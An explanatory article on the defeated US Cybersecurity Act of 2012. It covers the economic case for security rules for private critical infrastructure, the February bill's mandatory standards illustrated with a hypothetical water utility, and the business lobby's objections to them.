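# The Defeat of the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 and the Turn to Voluntary Measures by Executive Order

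## Private infrastructure and public security before 2012

The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 was a United States Senate bill to set security standards for the computer systems that run the country's power, water, finance and transport. Its sponsors introduced a version with mandatory requirements in February 2012 (S. 2105, the February bill) and one with a voluntary program in July (S. 3414, the July bill). Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, opposed both, and the Senate twice failed to end debate on the July bill. In February 2013 President Barack Obama issued an executive order to do what a president can do without Congress. American legislators have since faced the same choice between binding and voluntary rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

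The dispute of 2012 was about critical infrastructure, which Congress defined in 2001 as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety (quoted in Chung, 2018, *Critical Infrastructure, Cybersecurity, and Market Failure*). By 2008 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which coordinates the protection of this infrastructure, had sorted it into 18 sectors, including banking, dams and critical manufacturing (Moteff, 2011, *Critical Infrastructures*, a report for Congress).

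Most of these assets belong to private companies. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican sponsor of the 2012 bill, put the share at 85 percent in a floor speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2012). That figure was often repeated, though Paul Rosenzweig, in a 2011 essay for the Hoover Institution, could find no authoritative source for a similar claim that 85 to 90 percent of cyber infrastructure is privately owned. The case for regulation depends on how much private owners have reason to spend on security, not on the exact share they own.

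### Why an owner may spend too little

An attack on a power company hurts both the company and everyone who loses power. Economists call the second kind of harm a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision behind it. In the 2010 article *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, Moore applied this idea to utilities, arguing that a long blackout costs society more than the utility loses in revenue, so the utility can be expected to invest too little in preventing it.

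Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a successful attack would cost a utility $40 million in repairs and lost sales, and cost its customers and their neighbors another $960 million. A safeguard priced at $2 million a year would cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. For the utility, that cut is worth 1 percent of $40 million, or $400,000 a year, so it would lose $1.6 million a year by buying the safeguard. For society as a whole, the cut is worth 1 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million a year, which is five times the price. A well-run utility would therefore turn down any safeguard with this effect that costs more than $400,000 a year, even though society would benefit from any that costs less than $10 million.

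The utility would adopt the safeguard if it received a subsidy of a little over $1.6 million a year. It would also do so if it had to compensate the neighbors, provided that courts enforced this duty and the utility had $960 million to pay. Alternatively, a regulator could require the safeguard. Moore reviewed legal scholarship on these choices and found that liability deters poorly when firms often escape it or cannot pay in full, and that safety rules work poorly when the regulator doesn't know how large the harm is or what the minimum standard should be. Moore thought cybersecurity had all of these problems and recommended at least requiring companies to disclose intrusions into their control systems.

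Sales (2013), in *Regulating Cyber-Security*, added that the gap should be widest where customers cannot leave. An online retailer with poor security may lose business to a rival, but a household usually has only one power company. Sales cited findings that electric companies took an average of 331 days to install security patches on their control systems and that many still used the vendor's default passwords. Even so, Sales would have had companies provide only a baseline of security, with the government defending the most sensitive ones against foreign militaries. Sales compared this to the Second World War, when nobody expected factories to buy their own anti-aircraft guns.

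The evidence for all this was weaker than the theory. Powell (2005), in *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, pointed to the money and staff that financial firms already devoted to security, and inferred that it must bring them a good private return. That inference is reasonable for banks, which compete for customers, but weaker for a local monopoly. Garcia and Horowitz objected that President George W. Bush's 2003 cybersecurity strategy made market failure a ground for government action when there was little empirical or theoretical work to establish one. Much of the later evidence was survey data from security vendors, and Sales conceded that the vendor McAfee's surveys were not statistically valid samples and that McAfee stood to gain from alarming results. In May 2012, according to Chung's summary, Rosenzweig objected that governments can also deal with externalities through subsidies, taxes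 or liability, and that regulation is an especially poor choice in a field that changes so quickly. The arithmetic above is compatible with that view, since it establishes a gap but not how to close it.

### The partnership built from 1998

For more than a decade, the government relied on voluntary cooperation from industry to protect infrastructure. In July 1996, President Bill Clinton set up a commission on infrastructure protection, which the Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes as the first national effort of its kind. The commission reported in October 1997 that it saw no immediate crisis but good reason to act, above all on computer security, and it recommended closer cooperation between government and industry.

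Clinton adopted that approach in May 1998 in Presidential Decision Directive 63, which set the goal that within five years the country would be able to protect its critical infrastructure from deliberate attack. In a public white paper, the Clinton Administration (1998) called market incentives "the first choice" and reserved regulation for "a material failure of the market". Each sector got a lead agency, such as the Treasury for banking, whose liaison official would work with an industry coordinator on a plan for the sector. The administration also urged companies to set up information sharing and analysis centers, where they could pool data on threats and intrusions, and left the design of the centers to them.

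The Bush administration kept the model and enlarged it. A sector coordinating council, an industry-run body that represents its sector in dealings with the government, replaced the single industry coordinator. Its counterpart was a council of officials. The water sector's council, for instance, drew two owners or operators from each of eight organizations. In June 2006, eighteen months after the deadline Bush had set, DHS approved the National Infrastructure Protection Plan. It laid out a common procedure for all sectors: identify the important assets, assess threats, weaknesses and consequences, rank the risks, and choose the measures that reduce them most for the money.

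Seventeen sectors submitted their own plans on time. DHS published seven and restricted the rest to official use. Congressional auditors reviewed nine of the plans and could not tell how much progress any sector had made in protecting its key assets. Information sharing is just as hard to judge. DHS acknowledged only 29 submissions of protected infrastructure information in February 2005 and reported about 5,400 by July 2007, but Moteff was still unsure how much companies were sharing or how useful it was. Companies feared that disclosure might lead to bad publicity, new regulation or lawsuits. Moore found the sharing centers useful but no substitute for disclosure, because many kept incidents secret from the public and from other companies that could have learned from them.

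Some sectors did have binding rules, and these were a patchwork:

- **Nuclear power.** Plants had to meet specific standards against specific types of attack, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforced.
- **Bulk electricity.** Under a 2005 statute the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could approve and enforce standards written by an industry body. In 2008 it approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for large generators and high-voltage lines. Local distribution lay outside them.
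- **Chemicals.** In 2006 Congress authorized DHS to require vulnerability assessments and security plans from certain plants. DHS aimed to have 75 percent of inspected high-risk plants in compliance in fiscal year 2008 and reported zero, because the compliance program had not begun.
- **Ports and drinking water.** Port facilities had to write security plans for the Coast Guard to review. Community water systems had to assess their weaknesses and revise their emergency plans, though they did not have to reach any set level of security.
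- **Finance and health.** Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, regulators required banks to run written information security programs. Federal health privacy law put comparable duties on hospitals and insurers. Both sets of rules were mainly about customers' and patients' records.

Oil and gas companies, telecommunications carriers and the information technology industry had no comparable duties; the government only encouraged them to assess their weaknesses. It imposed security requirements in some sectors, under different statutes and with different aims, so Sales went too far in writing that it imposed none on companies. Nobody had authority to set a minimum across sectors.

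### What a president can order and what takes a statute

Clinton's directive also shows the limits of presidential authority. Clinton could order every federal department to write, within 180 days, a plan for protecting its own systems. His administration said only that private owners "should be encouraged" to do something similar.

An executive order has the same limit. It directs federal agencies in how to use powers that they or the president already hold. A president can use one to set priorities, commission guidance, or tell a regulator to review its existing rules, but only a statute can create a new regulatory power, a new fine, or a shield against lawsuits for companies that cooperate. When companies wanted assurance that the public could not obtain the security information they gave DHS, and that nobody could use it against them in a civil suit, Congress had to provide it, which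 it did in the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. In July 1999 Clinton created an advisory council of infrastructure owners and state officials by executive order, and named 18 members shortly before leaving office. Bush rescinded the order before the council could meet, then set up a very similar council under a new order.

A statute lasts until Congress changes it, but it is much harder to get. Both houses must pass the same text, and in the Senate a simple majority is often not enough. Senators can prolong debate on a bill of this kind indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it, a step known as cloture. In 2012 the Democrats and the two independents who sat with them held 53 seats, so any cybersecurity bill needed at least seven Republican votes to reach 60.

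### What the intrusions had shown

Interest in a statute grew with the evidence of danger. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory had remotely destroyed a large diesel generator by sending commands to its control system. Moore explained that this was possible because these systems' protocols do little to check who is sending a command, so anyone who can reach the network can pass for a legitimate operator. Utilities were linking their control systems to the internet, at least indirectly, because remote administration was easier.

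In June 2009, someone introduced Stuxnet, a self-spreading malicious program, into the computers controlling Iran's uranium enrichment. It took over the industrial controllers and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges by making them spin until they broke. Observers widely assume that the United States and Israel built it, though neither had confirmed this as of 2018, when Chung wrote. Owners of American infrastructure had sometimes told senators not to worry because their control systems were not on the internet. Joseph Lieberman, the Connecticut independent who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, answered in the Congressional Record that truly isolated systems hardly existed, and that Stuxnet had shown isolation was no defense, since one infected thumb drive was enough to get in.

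Spying was far more common than sabotage. Intruders, reportedly Chinese, broke into Google's email service and into RSA, a company that supplied login credentials to the Pentagon and defense contractors. McAfee studied 70 cases of data theft, whose victims included 13 defense contractors and six industrial plants. Anonymous intelligence officials told reporters that Chinese and Russian operatives had repeatedly broken into the power grid. Sales presented this as fact and added that the intruders had left "logic bombs", code that runs at a set time or when a set condition is met, but Moore noted that no official had described the intrusions on the record.

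By 2012 it was clear that software could wreck machinery and that foreign intruders could get into well-defended American companies. But no cyberattack was publicly known to have disabled American infrastructure. The first confirmed cyberattack to shut down a power grid anywhere came in Ukraine in December 2015. The senators who wanted mandatory standards were asking their colleagues to impose costs to prevent a disaster that had not yet happened, which is why Lieberman kept returning to the warnings that had gone unheeded before September 11, 2001.

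### The bills of 2009 to 2011

Two Senate committees worked on the problem separately. In April 2009 Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, the Democratic chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Olympia Snowe, a Republican, introduced a bill that included rules for private networks. The committee later approved a version of it. In June 2010 Lieberman, Collins and Thomas Carper, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act to create a White House office for cyberspace policy and a national cybersecurity center, and to address the security of the most critical private systems.

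One provision, section 249, dominated the public debate. It would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and order emergency measures at covered infrastructure. The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible and would lapse after 30 days unless the president extended them. The press called the provision an internet "kill switch". Lieberman dismissed that as "total misinformation", then told a CNN interviewer that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that "we need to have that here, too". The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups asked how the government would decide which communications systems were critical and how it would protect free speech in an emergency. A later amendment limited an emergency to 120 days unless Congress approved a longer one.

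The sponsors replied that they were narrowing an existing power, since the Communications Act of 1934 let the president take over electronic communications in time of war. They may have had the better legal argument, but the 1934 power stayed unchanged. Lieberman told the Senate in 2012 that the provision had been "so widely misunderstood or misrepresented that we dropped it".

The homeland security committee approved the 2010 bill, but the full Senate never took it up. Its three sponsors introduced a very similar bill in February 2011 with a more reassuring name, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act.

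In May 2011 the White House sent Congress its own proposal. The Secretary of Homeland Security would designate the critical sites. Their owners would have to write cybersecurity plans, have accredited outside evaluators assess them, and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees what public companies disclose to investors. This was a sharp change from the 1998 white paper, which had preferred that owners take part voluntarily.

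Several committees now had internet bills, and Majority Leader Harry Reid told them to agree on one, according to the chronology in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Cybersecurity*. Lieberman and Collins spent the rest of 2011 merging their bill with Rockefeller's. Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, contributed to the part on information sharing, and the four introduced the merged bill on February 14, 2012.

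## The February 2012 bill and its mandatory standards

Most of the February bill's nine titles dealt with less disputed matters, such as federal networks, research, hiring and information sharing, and even the Chamber praised several of them. The fight was over Title I, which would have let DHS set binding security standards for private infrastructure. At a hearing printed as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Securing America's Future* (2012), James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compared the bill without Title I to a car without an engine.

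Title I of the U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012) set out four steps. First, DHS would assess the risks in each sector. Second, it would designate the systems whose loss would do the most harm. Third, it would adopt performance requirements stating the security results those systems had to reach. Fourth, each owner would choose its own measures for meeting the requirements and report every year on whether they had worked.

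A hypothetical company, Harrow Water, illustrates how this would have worked. Harrow supplies a city of two million people through one main pumping station. An outside contractor remotely maintains the computers that control the pumps. Existing federal law does not require Harrow or other water systems to meet a set level of security.

### Which systems the bill covered

Under section 102, DHS would have had 90 days from enactment to rank the sectors by immediate risk. Chemical Facility Security News (2012), a specialist blog, predicted that DHS was sure to miss the deadline. DHS would then have studied each sector in detail, starting with the most endangered. It would have had to consider what attackers could do, how many people might die, how far the damage would spread to other infrastructure, and how well market forces were already pushing companies to improve security. The last factor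 would have made DHS examine, in each sector, the market failure that economists had mostly argued from theory. In the water sector, the study would have covered Harrow's pump controllers as well as its office computers, because the bill's definition of information infrastructure included "programmable electronic devices".

Section 103 told DHS how to choose "covered critical infrastructure", the only infrastructure to which the new duties applied. DHS could designate a system or asset only if damage or unauthorized access to it "could reasonably result in" one of these outcomes:

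- **Loss of life-sustaining services**, such as water, energy or food, on a scale that would cause either a mass casualty event with "an extraordinary number of fatalities" or mass evacuations "with a prolonged absence".
- **Catastrophic economic damage**, such as the failure or substantial disruption of a financial market, the sustained disruption of a transportation system, or other systemic, long-term damage to the economy.
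- **Severe degradation of national security** or of national security capabilities, including intelligence and defense.

DHS had to show only that an attack could reasonably have such a result, not that one was likely. Suppose that Harrow's main pumps would take months to replace. If an intruder destroyed them, the city would have no drinking water, working toilets or fire hydrants, and most residents would have to leave. The pumping station would therefore meet the evacuation test. Harrow's billing system would not, and DHS would have to leave it alone because the bill applied to particular systems rather than whole companies. The legal case would be harder to make for an attack that poisoned the water but kept it flowing. The clause covered deaths from an interruption of service, so DHS would have to argue that undrinkable water is an interruption.

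After designating the pumping station, DHS had 30 days to notify Harrow and give its reasons. Harrow could ask DHS to reconsider, and then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but it had to comply in the meantime. DHS also had to review its designations at least once a year.

Lieberman called the threshold "a tight and high standard", but two witnesses who supported the bill thought it was too high. Baker (2012), who had spent four years as an assistant secretary at DHS, warned in *Securing America's Future* that courts would have to give effect to every adjective in the threshold's wording. A rural power company, for example, could escape regulation by arguing that an attack on it would kill only an ordinary number of people.

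In *Securing America's Future*, Lewis (2012) expected attacks on the scale of Stuxnet, the Northeast blackout of 2003 or the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge. None of these had caused mass casualties or evacuations, so Lewis feared that the bill's threshold would give attackers a list of undefended targets. But Lewis gave too little weight to the economic test, which counted substantially disrupting a financial market as catastrophic. A flash crash that lasted for weeks would surely have qualified.

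Lewis's objection is stronger for small utilities. If an attack cut off a town of 30,000 people for a week, the residents would get by on bottled water and tanker trucks, so DHS could not designate the town's water system, however poor its security. The bill also applied its test to each system separately, so none of these towns would have a duty to prepare even if an attacker could hit fifty of them at once.

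### Requirements from industry, measures from the owner

Section 104 limited how DHS could set the performance requirements. DHS had to invite proposals from owners, standards bodies, state and local governments, and groups such as the sector coordinating councils. It also had to collect existing industry standards and adopt whichever proposals or standards satisfied the law. It could write its own requirements only if none of these satisfied the law, and even then it had to consult the owners. Collins told the Senate that this was "extremely unlikely to happen", according to the Congressional Record. Her prediction depended on the judgment of a future Secretary of Homeland Security, who would decide whether industry's proposals were good enough.

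Suppose the water sector's council proposes, and DHS adopts, a requirement that no outsider can take control of the pumps and that staff can restore pumping by hand within two hours. Harrow might meet it by disconnecting the pump controls from every outside network, or by keeping the contractor's remote connection, adding strict identity checks, and fitting mechanical limits that stop a pump before it destroys itself. Section 105 let Harrow choose. The company had to report its choice to DHS and to its existing federal regulator, but DHS could recommend a particular measure only if Harrow asked.

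Baker thought this approach was both more flexible and more demanding than ordinary regulation. A new federal regulation takes two or three years to write, and malicious software goes through several generations in that time, so a rule that prescribed a particular identity check might be out of date before it took effect. Under a performance requirement, if intruders learned to defeat Harrow's identity checks, the company would have to strengthen them without waiting for a new rule. Scott Charney of Microsoft, another witness, also supported letting the government define the outcome and the owner choose the means.

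Harrow would need a plan for responding to incidents and keeping the water running, and it would have to report "significant cyber incidents". The bill did not define "significant" or set a reporting deadline in hours or days. It left such details to regulations that DHS would have to issue within a year of enactment.

### Certification, penalties and the liability shield

To show compliance each year, Harrow could either certify in writing whether it had effective measures in place or submit an assessment by an outside assessor whom DHS had certified. The White House proposal of May 2011 had required outside evaluation, so the option to self-certify was a large concession to owners. DHS could still carry out its own assessment if, for example, it had intelligence about a threat or reasonably suspected that Harrow wasn't complying. Harrow would then have to give the assessors reasonable access.

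Under the bill, an owner would face a civil penalty only if it broke the rules and then failed to fix the problem in "an appropriate timeframe". The bill set no amounts, and Lieberman explained at the hearing that DHS would propose them in its rulemaking. An owner's customers could not sue to enforce the requirements. The sector's existing regulator would normally enforce them, but DHS could step in if there was no such regulator, if the regulator asked it to, or if the regulator ignored DHS's request to act.

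Baker saw a loophole in this. A company might wait until the government sued it over a false certification, then adopt better measures and claim it had remedied the violation in time. Suppose the safeguard Harrow needs, like the utility's in the earlier example, costs $1.6 million a year more than it saves. If DHS catches Harrow after three years without the safeguard and Harrow promptly installs it, the company has saved $4.8 million and owes no penalty.

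Harrow would have had to certify falsely to get that far. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, and few executives would risk it. But a company that honestly misjudged its security, or avoided examining it closely, had little to fear from the penalties.

The bill also rewarded compliance with protection from punitive damages, which courts can award to punish misconduct, on top of compensation for the victims. Under section 105(e), an owner would owe no punitive damages for a cyber incident if its measures satisfied the requirements, it had certified this or passed an assessment (or received an exemption), and it was in "substantial compliance" when the incident occurred. Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, thought such a waiver "fairly unique" in legislation. Victims could still sue for full compensation.

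Customers and investors would have learned little about companies' security under the bill. It kept certifications and assessments confidential, under the protection that Congress had created in 2002 for companies' voluntary submissions to DHS. Rockefeller had also agreed to leave out a provision on the cyber risks that companies must disclose to investors, and planned to offer it later as an amendment. Without disclosure, a utility with poor security would have faced pressure from the government but little from the people who depended on it.

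### The exemptions

An owner could be exempt from the new requirements in three ways. DHS could not add requirements where existing regulations already demanded an appropriate level of security. The president could exempt part of the covered infrastructure if its regulator had strong enough rules and enforcement, and nuclear power would have been an obvious candidate. An individual owner could also show DHS, at least every three years, that its system was already secure enough or that compliance would not substantially improve its security. Harrow had no existing security rules to rely on, so it could have used only the third way.

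The bill would also have preempted any state or local rule that expressly required comparable cybersecurity practices for covered infrastructure. It would have left other state law in place, apart from the limit on punitive damages.

The most disputed exemption was for commercial information technology. Section 103 barred DHS from designating a commercial product, or services that support one, as covered infrastructure. DHS could still designate a system that used such products, as the law firm WilmerHale pointed out in its summary, *Senate Omnibus Cybersecurity Bill Emphasizes Critical Infrastructure Protection, Information-Sharing*. So DHS could cover Harrow's pumping station but not the company that made its controllers.

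Section 104 barred performance requirements that would let any federal official regulate commercial products or services such as installation, maintenance and repair, require owners to use or avoid a product, or regulate a product's design. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, a two-page summary for the public, mentioned only the ban on regulating design and development, the least controversial of these restrictions.

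Lewis accepted that part, agreeing that DHS should not tell companies how to write code, but wanted the other two restrictions removed. Attackers often get in through careless installation or remote maintenance. Lewis also described smart electricity meters whose designers had saved money on encryption by using a fixed list of numbers instead of a random number generator, which clever teenagers could have defeated in the 1990s. Lewis argued that section 104 would have prevented any federal agency from asking for a fix.

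That went further than the text. Suppose that every controller of the model Harrow uses has the same unchangeable factory password. DHS could not order the manufacturer to fix the flaw or tell Harrow to buy another model. It could probably require Harrow to keep intruders away from the controllers, because section 104 also required DHS to make owners reduce the risks it had identified. Lieberman told the witnesses that people in the administration read the bill this way.

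The difficult case is a rule that only authenticated users may send commands to the pumps, when this model cannot check who is sending them. The rule regulates Harrow, not the manufacturer, but in practice it forbids the product. Baker thought that the restrictions in section 104 cast doubt on such rules, though a court would have had to settle the matter. Baker also thought that the industry could reasonably ask for one of the two exclusions but not both.

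Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican who opposed the bill, suspected that the sponsors had added the exclusions to win political support. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, asked Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano why the bill left out internet service providers. The bill did not name them, but its definition of a commercial product could be read to include them. Napolitano answered that leaving them out avoided problems of international jurisdiction and that "it helps move the legislation along". Cisco and Oracle had praised the bill in a letter, and Microsoft testified for it. Napolitano's answer and the companies' support fit McCain's suspicion, but they don't prove that the companies would otherwise have opposed the bill.

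The bill also put no duties on outside contractors, because only owners had to comply and the definition of an owner excluded companies hired to run or manage a system. Harrow would have to write security terms into its maintenance contract. Yet the bill shielded operators as well as owners from punitive damages, and Baker saw no reason to reward companies that had no obligations.

### How long it would have taken

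Baker worried most about delay, and estimated how long a reluctant industry could hold off each step.

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Baker's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the sectors by risk | 90 days | 90 days |
| Assess one sector in detail | None | 1 to 2 years |
| Designate its covered systems | None | 1 to 2 years |
| Hear court appeals | None | 2 to 3 years |
| Set performance requirements | None | 2 years |
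| Collect certifications, then sue a company that resists | Regulations within 1 year of enactment | 2 years |

Baker put the total at eight to ten years, although the highest figures add up to about eleven. The time for appeals is the most doubtful part of the estimate, because an owner had to comply while it appealed. A lawsuit would cause delay only if a judge suspended the designation or DHS chose to wait for the outcome. Without any appeals, Baker's figures still come to at least six years.

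Baker wanted to keep the slow process for normal times, because it drew on industry's knowledge, but to let the Secretary shorten or skip steps in an emergency. The proposed amendment would have applied only to a present or imminent threat of the same severe harms that justified designation. The owner could still have chosen its own measures, but the Secretary would have set the deadline. The power was much narrower than the "kill switch" provision the sponsors had dropped, but it would have put emergency powers back into a bill that they were assuring the public had none.

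### An attack on the pumping station

Suppose the bill has become law and, four years later, an intruder steals the maintenance contractor's login, takes over the controllers and wrecks Harrow's main pumps. If DHS is still working on the requirements for water, Harrow has broken no federal standard. It also has no legal protection, because it cannot have met requirements that DHS has not set.

Now suppose the requirements are in force and Harrow has certified its compliance. It must report the attack. If DHS finds a fault in its security, Harrow can avoid a penalty by correcting the fault in time. Lawsuits would cost Harrow more. Suppose residents and businesses prove negligence and win $300 million in compensation, and a jury would add $200 million in punitive damages. The shield blocks the punitive damages, so Harrow owes $300 million instead of $500 million.

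The plaintiffs have a good argument against the shield. Harrow was required to keep outsiders from taking control of the pumps, and an outsider took control. When a rule prescribes a result, a successful attack is evidence that the owner fell short. Harrow would answer that the law required only "substantial compliance", and a favorable report from an outside assessor would support that defense far better than its own certificate. Owners would therefore have had a reason to pay for third-party assessments even though the bill let them certify themselves. The shield would not have covered harm from Harrow's other failures, such as waiting two days to warn the hospitals.

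No owner ever went through this process. The official *Bill Summary & Status* lists the hearing of February 16, two days after the sponsors introduced S. 2105, as the last major action on the bill.

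## The objections and the rival bills

At the hearing on February 16, Tom Ridge presented the Chamber's case against Title I. Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania and the first Secretary of Homeland Security, chaired the Chamber's task force on national security. He agreed that the danger was urgent and praised the parts of the bill on public awareness, international cooperation and federal networks. But in testimony printed in *Securing America's Future*, he argued that the country didn't need a law to identify and regulate critical infrastructure, because government and industry had been working on the problem together for ten years.

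Ridge thought that owners already had every reason to protect themselves, because they had shareholders, employees, customers and a brand to look after. He also thought they could judge the consequences of a failure better than a federal agency could. Collins replied that Chinese hackers had been inside the Chamber's own network for at least six months, and that the Chamber found out only when the FBI told it in May 2010. Ridge asked why the FBI had waited so long. Collins added that many chief information officers had told her they could not get their chief executives to take security seriously. Ridge said his experience with quite a few large companies was the opposite.

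Neither of them had figures. But even a company that calculates perfectly will count harm to others only to the extent that it costs the company money. Charney, whose employer, Microsoft, sold to many of these owners, thought the market was providing ordinary security well but meeting national security threats poorly: "You cannot make a market case for the Cold War."

### What the Chamber expected from regulation

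The sponsors described their approach as a light touch. In his written statement, Ridge predicted that the approach would become "overly prescriptive in practice" once officials began to apply it. His example was the program for chemical plants. He told Collins that after Congress passed that program, some members decided that it was not enough and that the rules might have to specify particular technologies. Napolitano had already told the committee that the new bill was less prescriptive than the chemical program.

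The bill's text mostly supports Napolitano. Owners would have chosen their own measures, and DHS could not have required or banned a commercial product. But the bill did not limit how specific a performance requirement could be. "No outsider can take control of the pumps" and "No one can reach the pumps remotely without proving their identity in two ways" both describe results, but the second leaves Harrow Water much less choice. DHS could have written such a requirement itself if industry's proposals were not good enough, so the bill as written allowed requirements to become somewhat more prescriptive. DHS would have needed a new statute to order companies to buy particular products, and that statute would have faced the same 60-vote threshold in the Senate.

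Ridge also expected companies to shift their effort from security to compliance. Harrow would have had to report its measures, keep its response plan up to date and show every year that it complied. Suppose it spends $1 million a year on security and this paperwork takes $100,000 of staff time. If the budget stays the same, Harrow has 10 percent less to spend on defending its pumps. But the requirement was meant to increase such budgets. If Harrow must also buy a $2 million safeguard that it would otherwise have turned down, it spends $3.1 million, $3 million of it on security. Ridge's objection is stronger for owners who were already secure. The bill let them apply for an exemption, but proving their case at least every three years would also have taken paperwork.

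Ridge also argued that regulation would make defenses uniform, so intruders who got past one company's protections could get past those of similar companies. Collins answered that owners, not the government, would choose the measures, so two water companies could meet the same requirement in different ways. Some copying was still likely, because once an assessor had approved one company's measures, its neighbors would have had good reason to buy the same ones, especially with protection from punitive damages at stake. But defenses were already alike without regulation, since many electric companies still used their vendors' default passwords. Ridge credited industry with writing its own security guides and standards, which also make defenses more alike.

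His fourth concern was outside audits, which he expected to be expensive, particularly for small businesses, and to give third parties access to companies' secrets. The cost objection applied more to the White House proposal of May 2011 than to the February bill, which let owners certify themselves. In *Senate Cybersecurity Bill*, a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Rosenzweig (2012) expected most owners to certify themselves at first because hardly any outside assessors existed.

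The concern about secrets was more serious. The bill would have kept an assessor's report on Harrow's weak points from the public, but an intruder could still have stolen it. Baker testified that even the most sophisticated security companies had failed to protect their most important secrets. Every extra copy of such a report adds some risk, and the benefit of an independent check has to outweigh it.

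Finally, Ridge opposed any duty to report significant cyber incidents, calling the threshold "incredibly broad" and warning that officials would receive more data than they could use. DHS's emergency response team had already received more than 106,000 incident reports in fiscal year 2011 and issued about 5,200 alerts. The bill required reports only of incidents that affected covered infrastructure, but it did not define "significant," so nobody could estimate how many more reports DHS would receive. The sponsors could have met this objection by adding a definition.

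Ridge also complained that the proposals put no matching duty on the government to share what it knew about threats. He was wrong about the U.S. Senate's February bill, since Section 105 called for procedures to keep each owner "regularly informed" of cybersecurity threats.

Ridge told the committee that the definition of covered infrastructure seemed to have "no walls, ceilings, or floors", while Baker and Lewis thought it covered too little. Both complaints are understandable. Nobody could know in advance how DHS or a court would interpret "catastrophic", so companies feared a broad reading and security experts feared a narrow one. Collins suggested that criticism from both sides meant "maybe we have gotten it just right", but it could equally have meant that the drafting was unclear.

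### Unknown costs and rejected concessions

When Senator Johnson asked whether anyone had tried to estimate the cost of compliance, Napolitano answered, "I do not know." She expected many owners to be at the right level already and thought basic security should be a normal part of doing business. Lieberman added that enforcement would cost a fraction of what a successful attack would.

Rosenzweig argued that the cost of compliance could not be estimated, because the bill only started a process for setting standards. Compliance might be cheap if it meant disconnecting a few systems, or very expensive if it meant installing advanced tools to detect intruders. He was right, but some of the uncertainty came from the flexibility that owners wanted. Congress could have estimated the cost of a list of compulsory measures much more easily, but the Chamber would have liked such a list even less. The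 bill required DHS to consider "available resources and anticipated consequences" when it set requirements, but did not require the benefits to exceed the costs. A clear test of that kind would have answered part of the objection.

Rosenzweig also thought the bill should have paid more attention to recovery, because attackers had the advantage and some attacks would succeed. The only real mention of recovery he found was the duty to keep continuity and response plans. But section 104 also required owners to reduce the consequences of the risks that DHS identified. DHS could have used that clause to require Harrow to be able to run its pumps by hand.

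Collins listed the changes that the sponsors had made in response to the Chamber, such as the exemptions and the protection from punitive damages, and asked whether the Chamber supported them. Ridge was grateful for some of them and presumed that the Chamber liked the liability protection. Collins then noticed a young woman behind him "nodding vigorously".

None of this changed the Chamber's position, because the sponsors were offering a milder mandate and the Chamber objected to any mandate. Ridge had argued in his opening remarks that "requirements and prescriptions are mandates, mandates are regulations", and that attackers would always move faster than regulators. He also appealed to fairness, saying that if Cisco and Microsoft needed freedom from regulation to respond quickly to threats, the same logic should apply to everyone else.

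The Chamber proposed improving the existing partnership instead. DHS and each sector would regularly publish a joint assessment of the sector's strengths and weaknesses, without using it as a basis for regulation. Ridge also proposed a public awareness campaign, modeled on the response to the H1N1 flu of 2009, to reduce simple attacks and free up experts for the harder ones. Both ideas were sensible, but neither would have compelled reluctant owners to act.

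Other opponents made similar arguments even after the sponsors made the program voluntary in July. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, warned of "check-the-box" security and of static rules that would divert money to compliance. In the group's *BRT CEO Letter to Senate Leaders Regarding Provisions in S. 3414*, Ajay Banga of MasterCard asked for more research before Congress gave any agency broad regulatory authority.

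Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying affiliate, announced on July 24 that it would count senators' votes on the July bill in its scorecard. In *"NO" on the Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), it conceded that the voluntary program was "marginally better than a fully mandatory paradigm", but warned that individual agencies might make the standards binding. It also expected companies to delay investment while they waited for DHS to write the standards. A voluntary program could not fully answer either group, because both also objected to what regulators might do with it later.

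### McCain on DHS and the process

McCain shared the business groups' dislike of regulation. He warned that "unelected bureaucrats" at DHS would issue rules that slowed job creation and diverted money from security to compliance. He also objected that the bill enlarged DHS but gave no new authority to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, or to the military's Cyber Command. McCain considered them the only institutions able to protect the country. He quoted General Keith Alexander, who led both, as saying that to stop a cyberattack "you have to see it in real time" and have the authority to act.

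Napolitano replied that DHS already used the NSA's expertise and did not want to build a second NSA. She thought a civilian department was better placed to work with private companies, partly because it operated under different privacy protections. Lieberman said that Alexander had never asked the committee for more authority. The Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Director of National Intelligence had endorsed the bill that week. The bill would also have required DHS to coordinate with the NSA's director when setting performance requirements.

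McCain and the sponsors were partly talking about different jobs. Cyber Command might be able to block an attack on its way to Harrow Water, but that would not fix the password on Harrow's pump controllers. If military agencies watched private networks in real time, Congress would also have to decide how much of the public's traffic they could see. McCain had better grounds for doubting that DHS could run the program. When Senator Mark Pryor, an Arkansas Democrat, raised the delays in DHS's chemical program, Napolitano said that no one was more displeased with its problems than she was and promised that DHS had learned from them.

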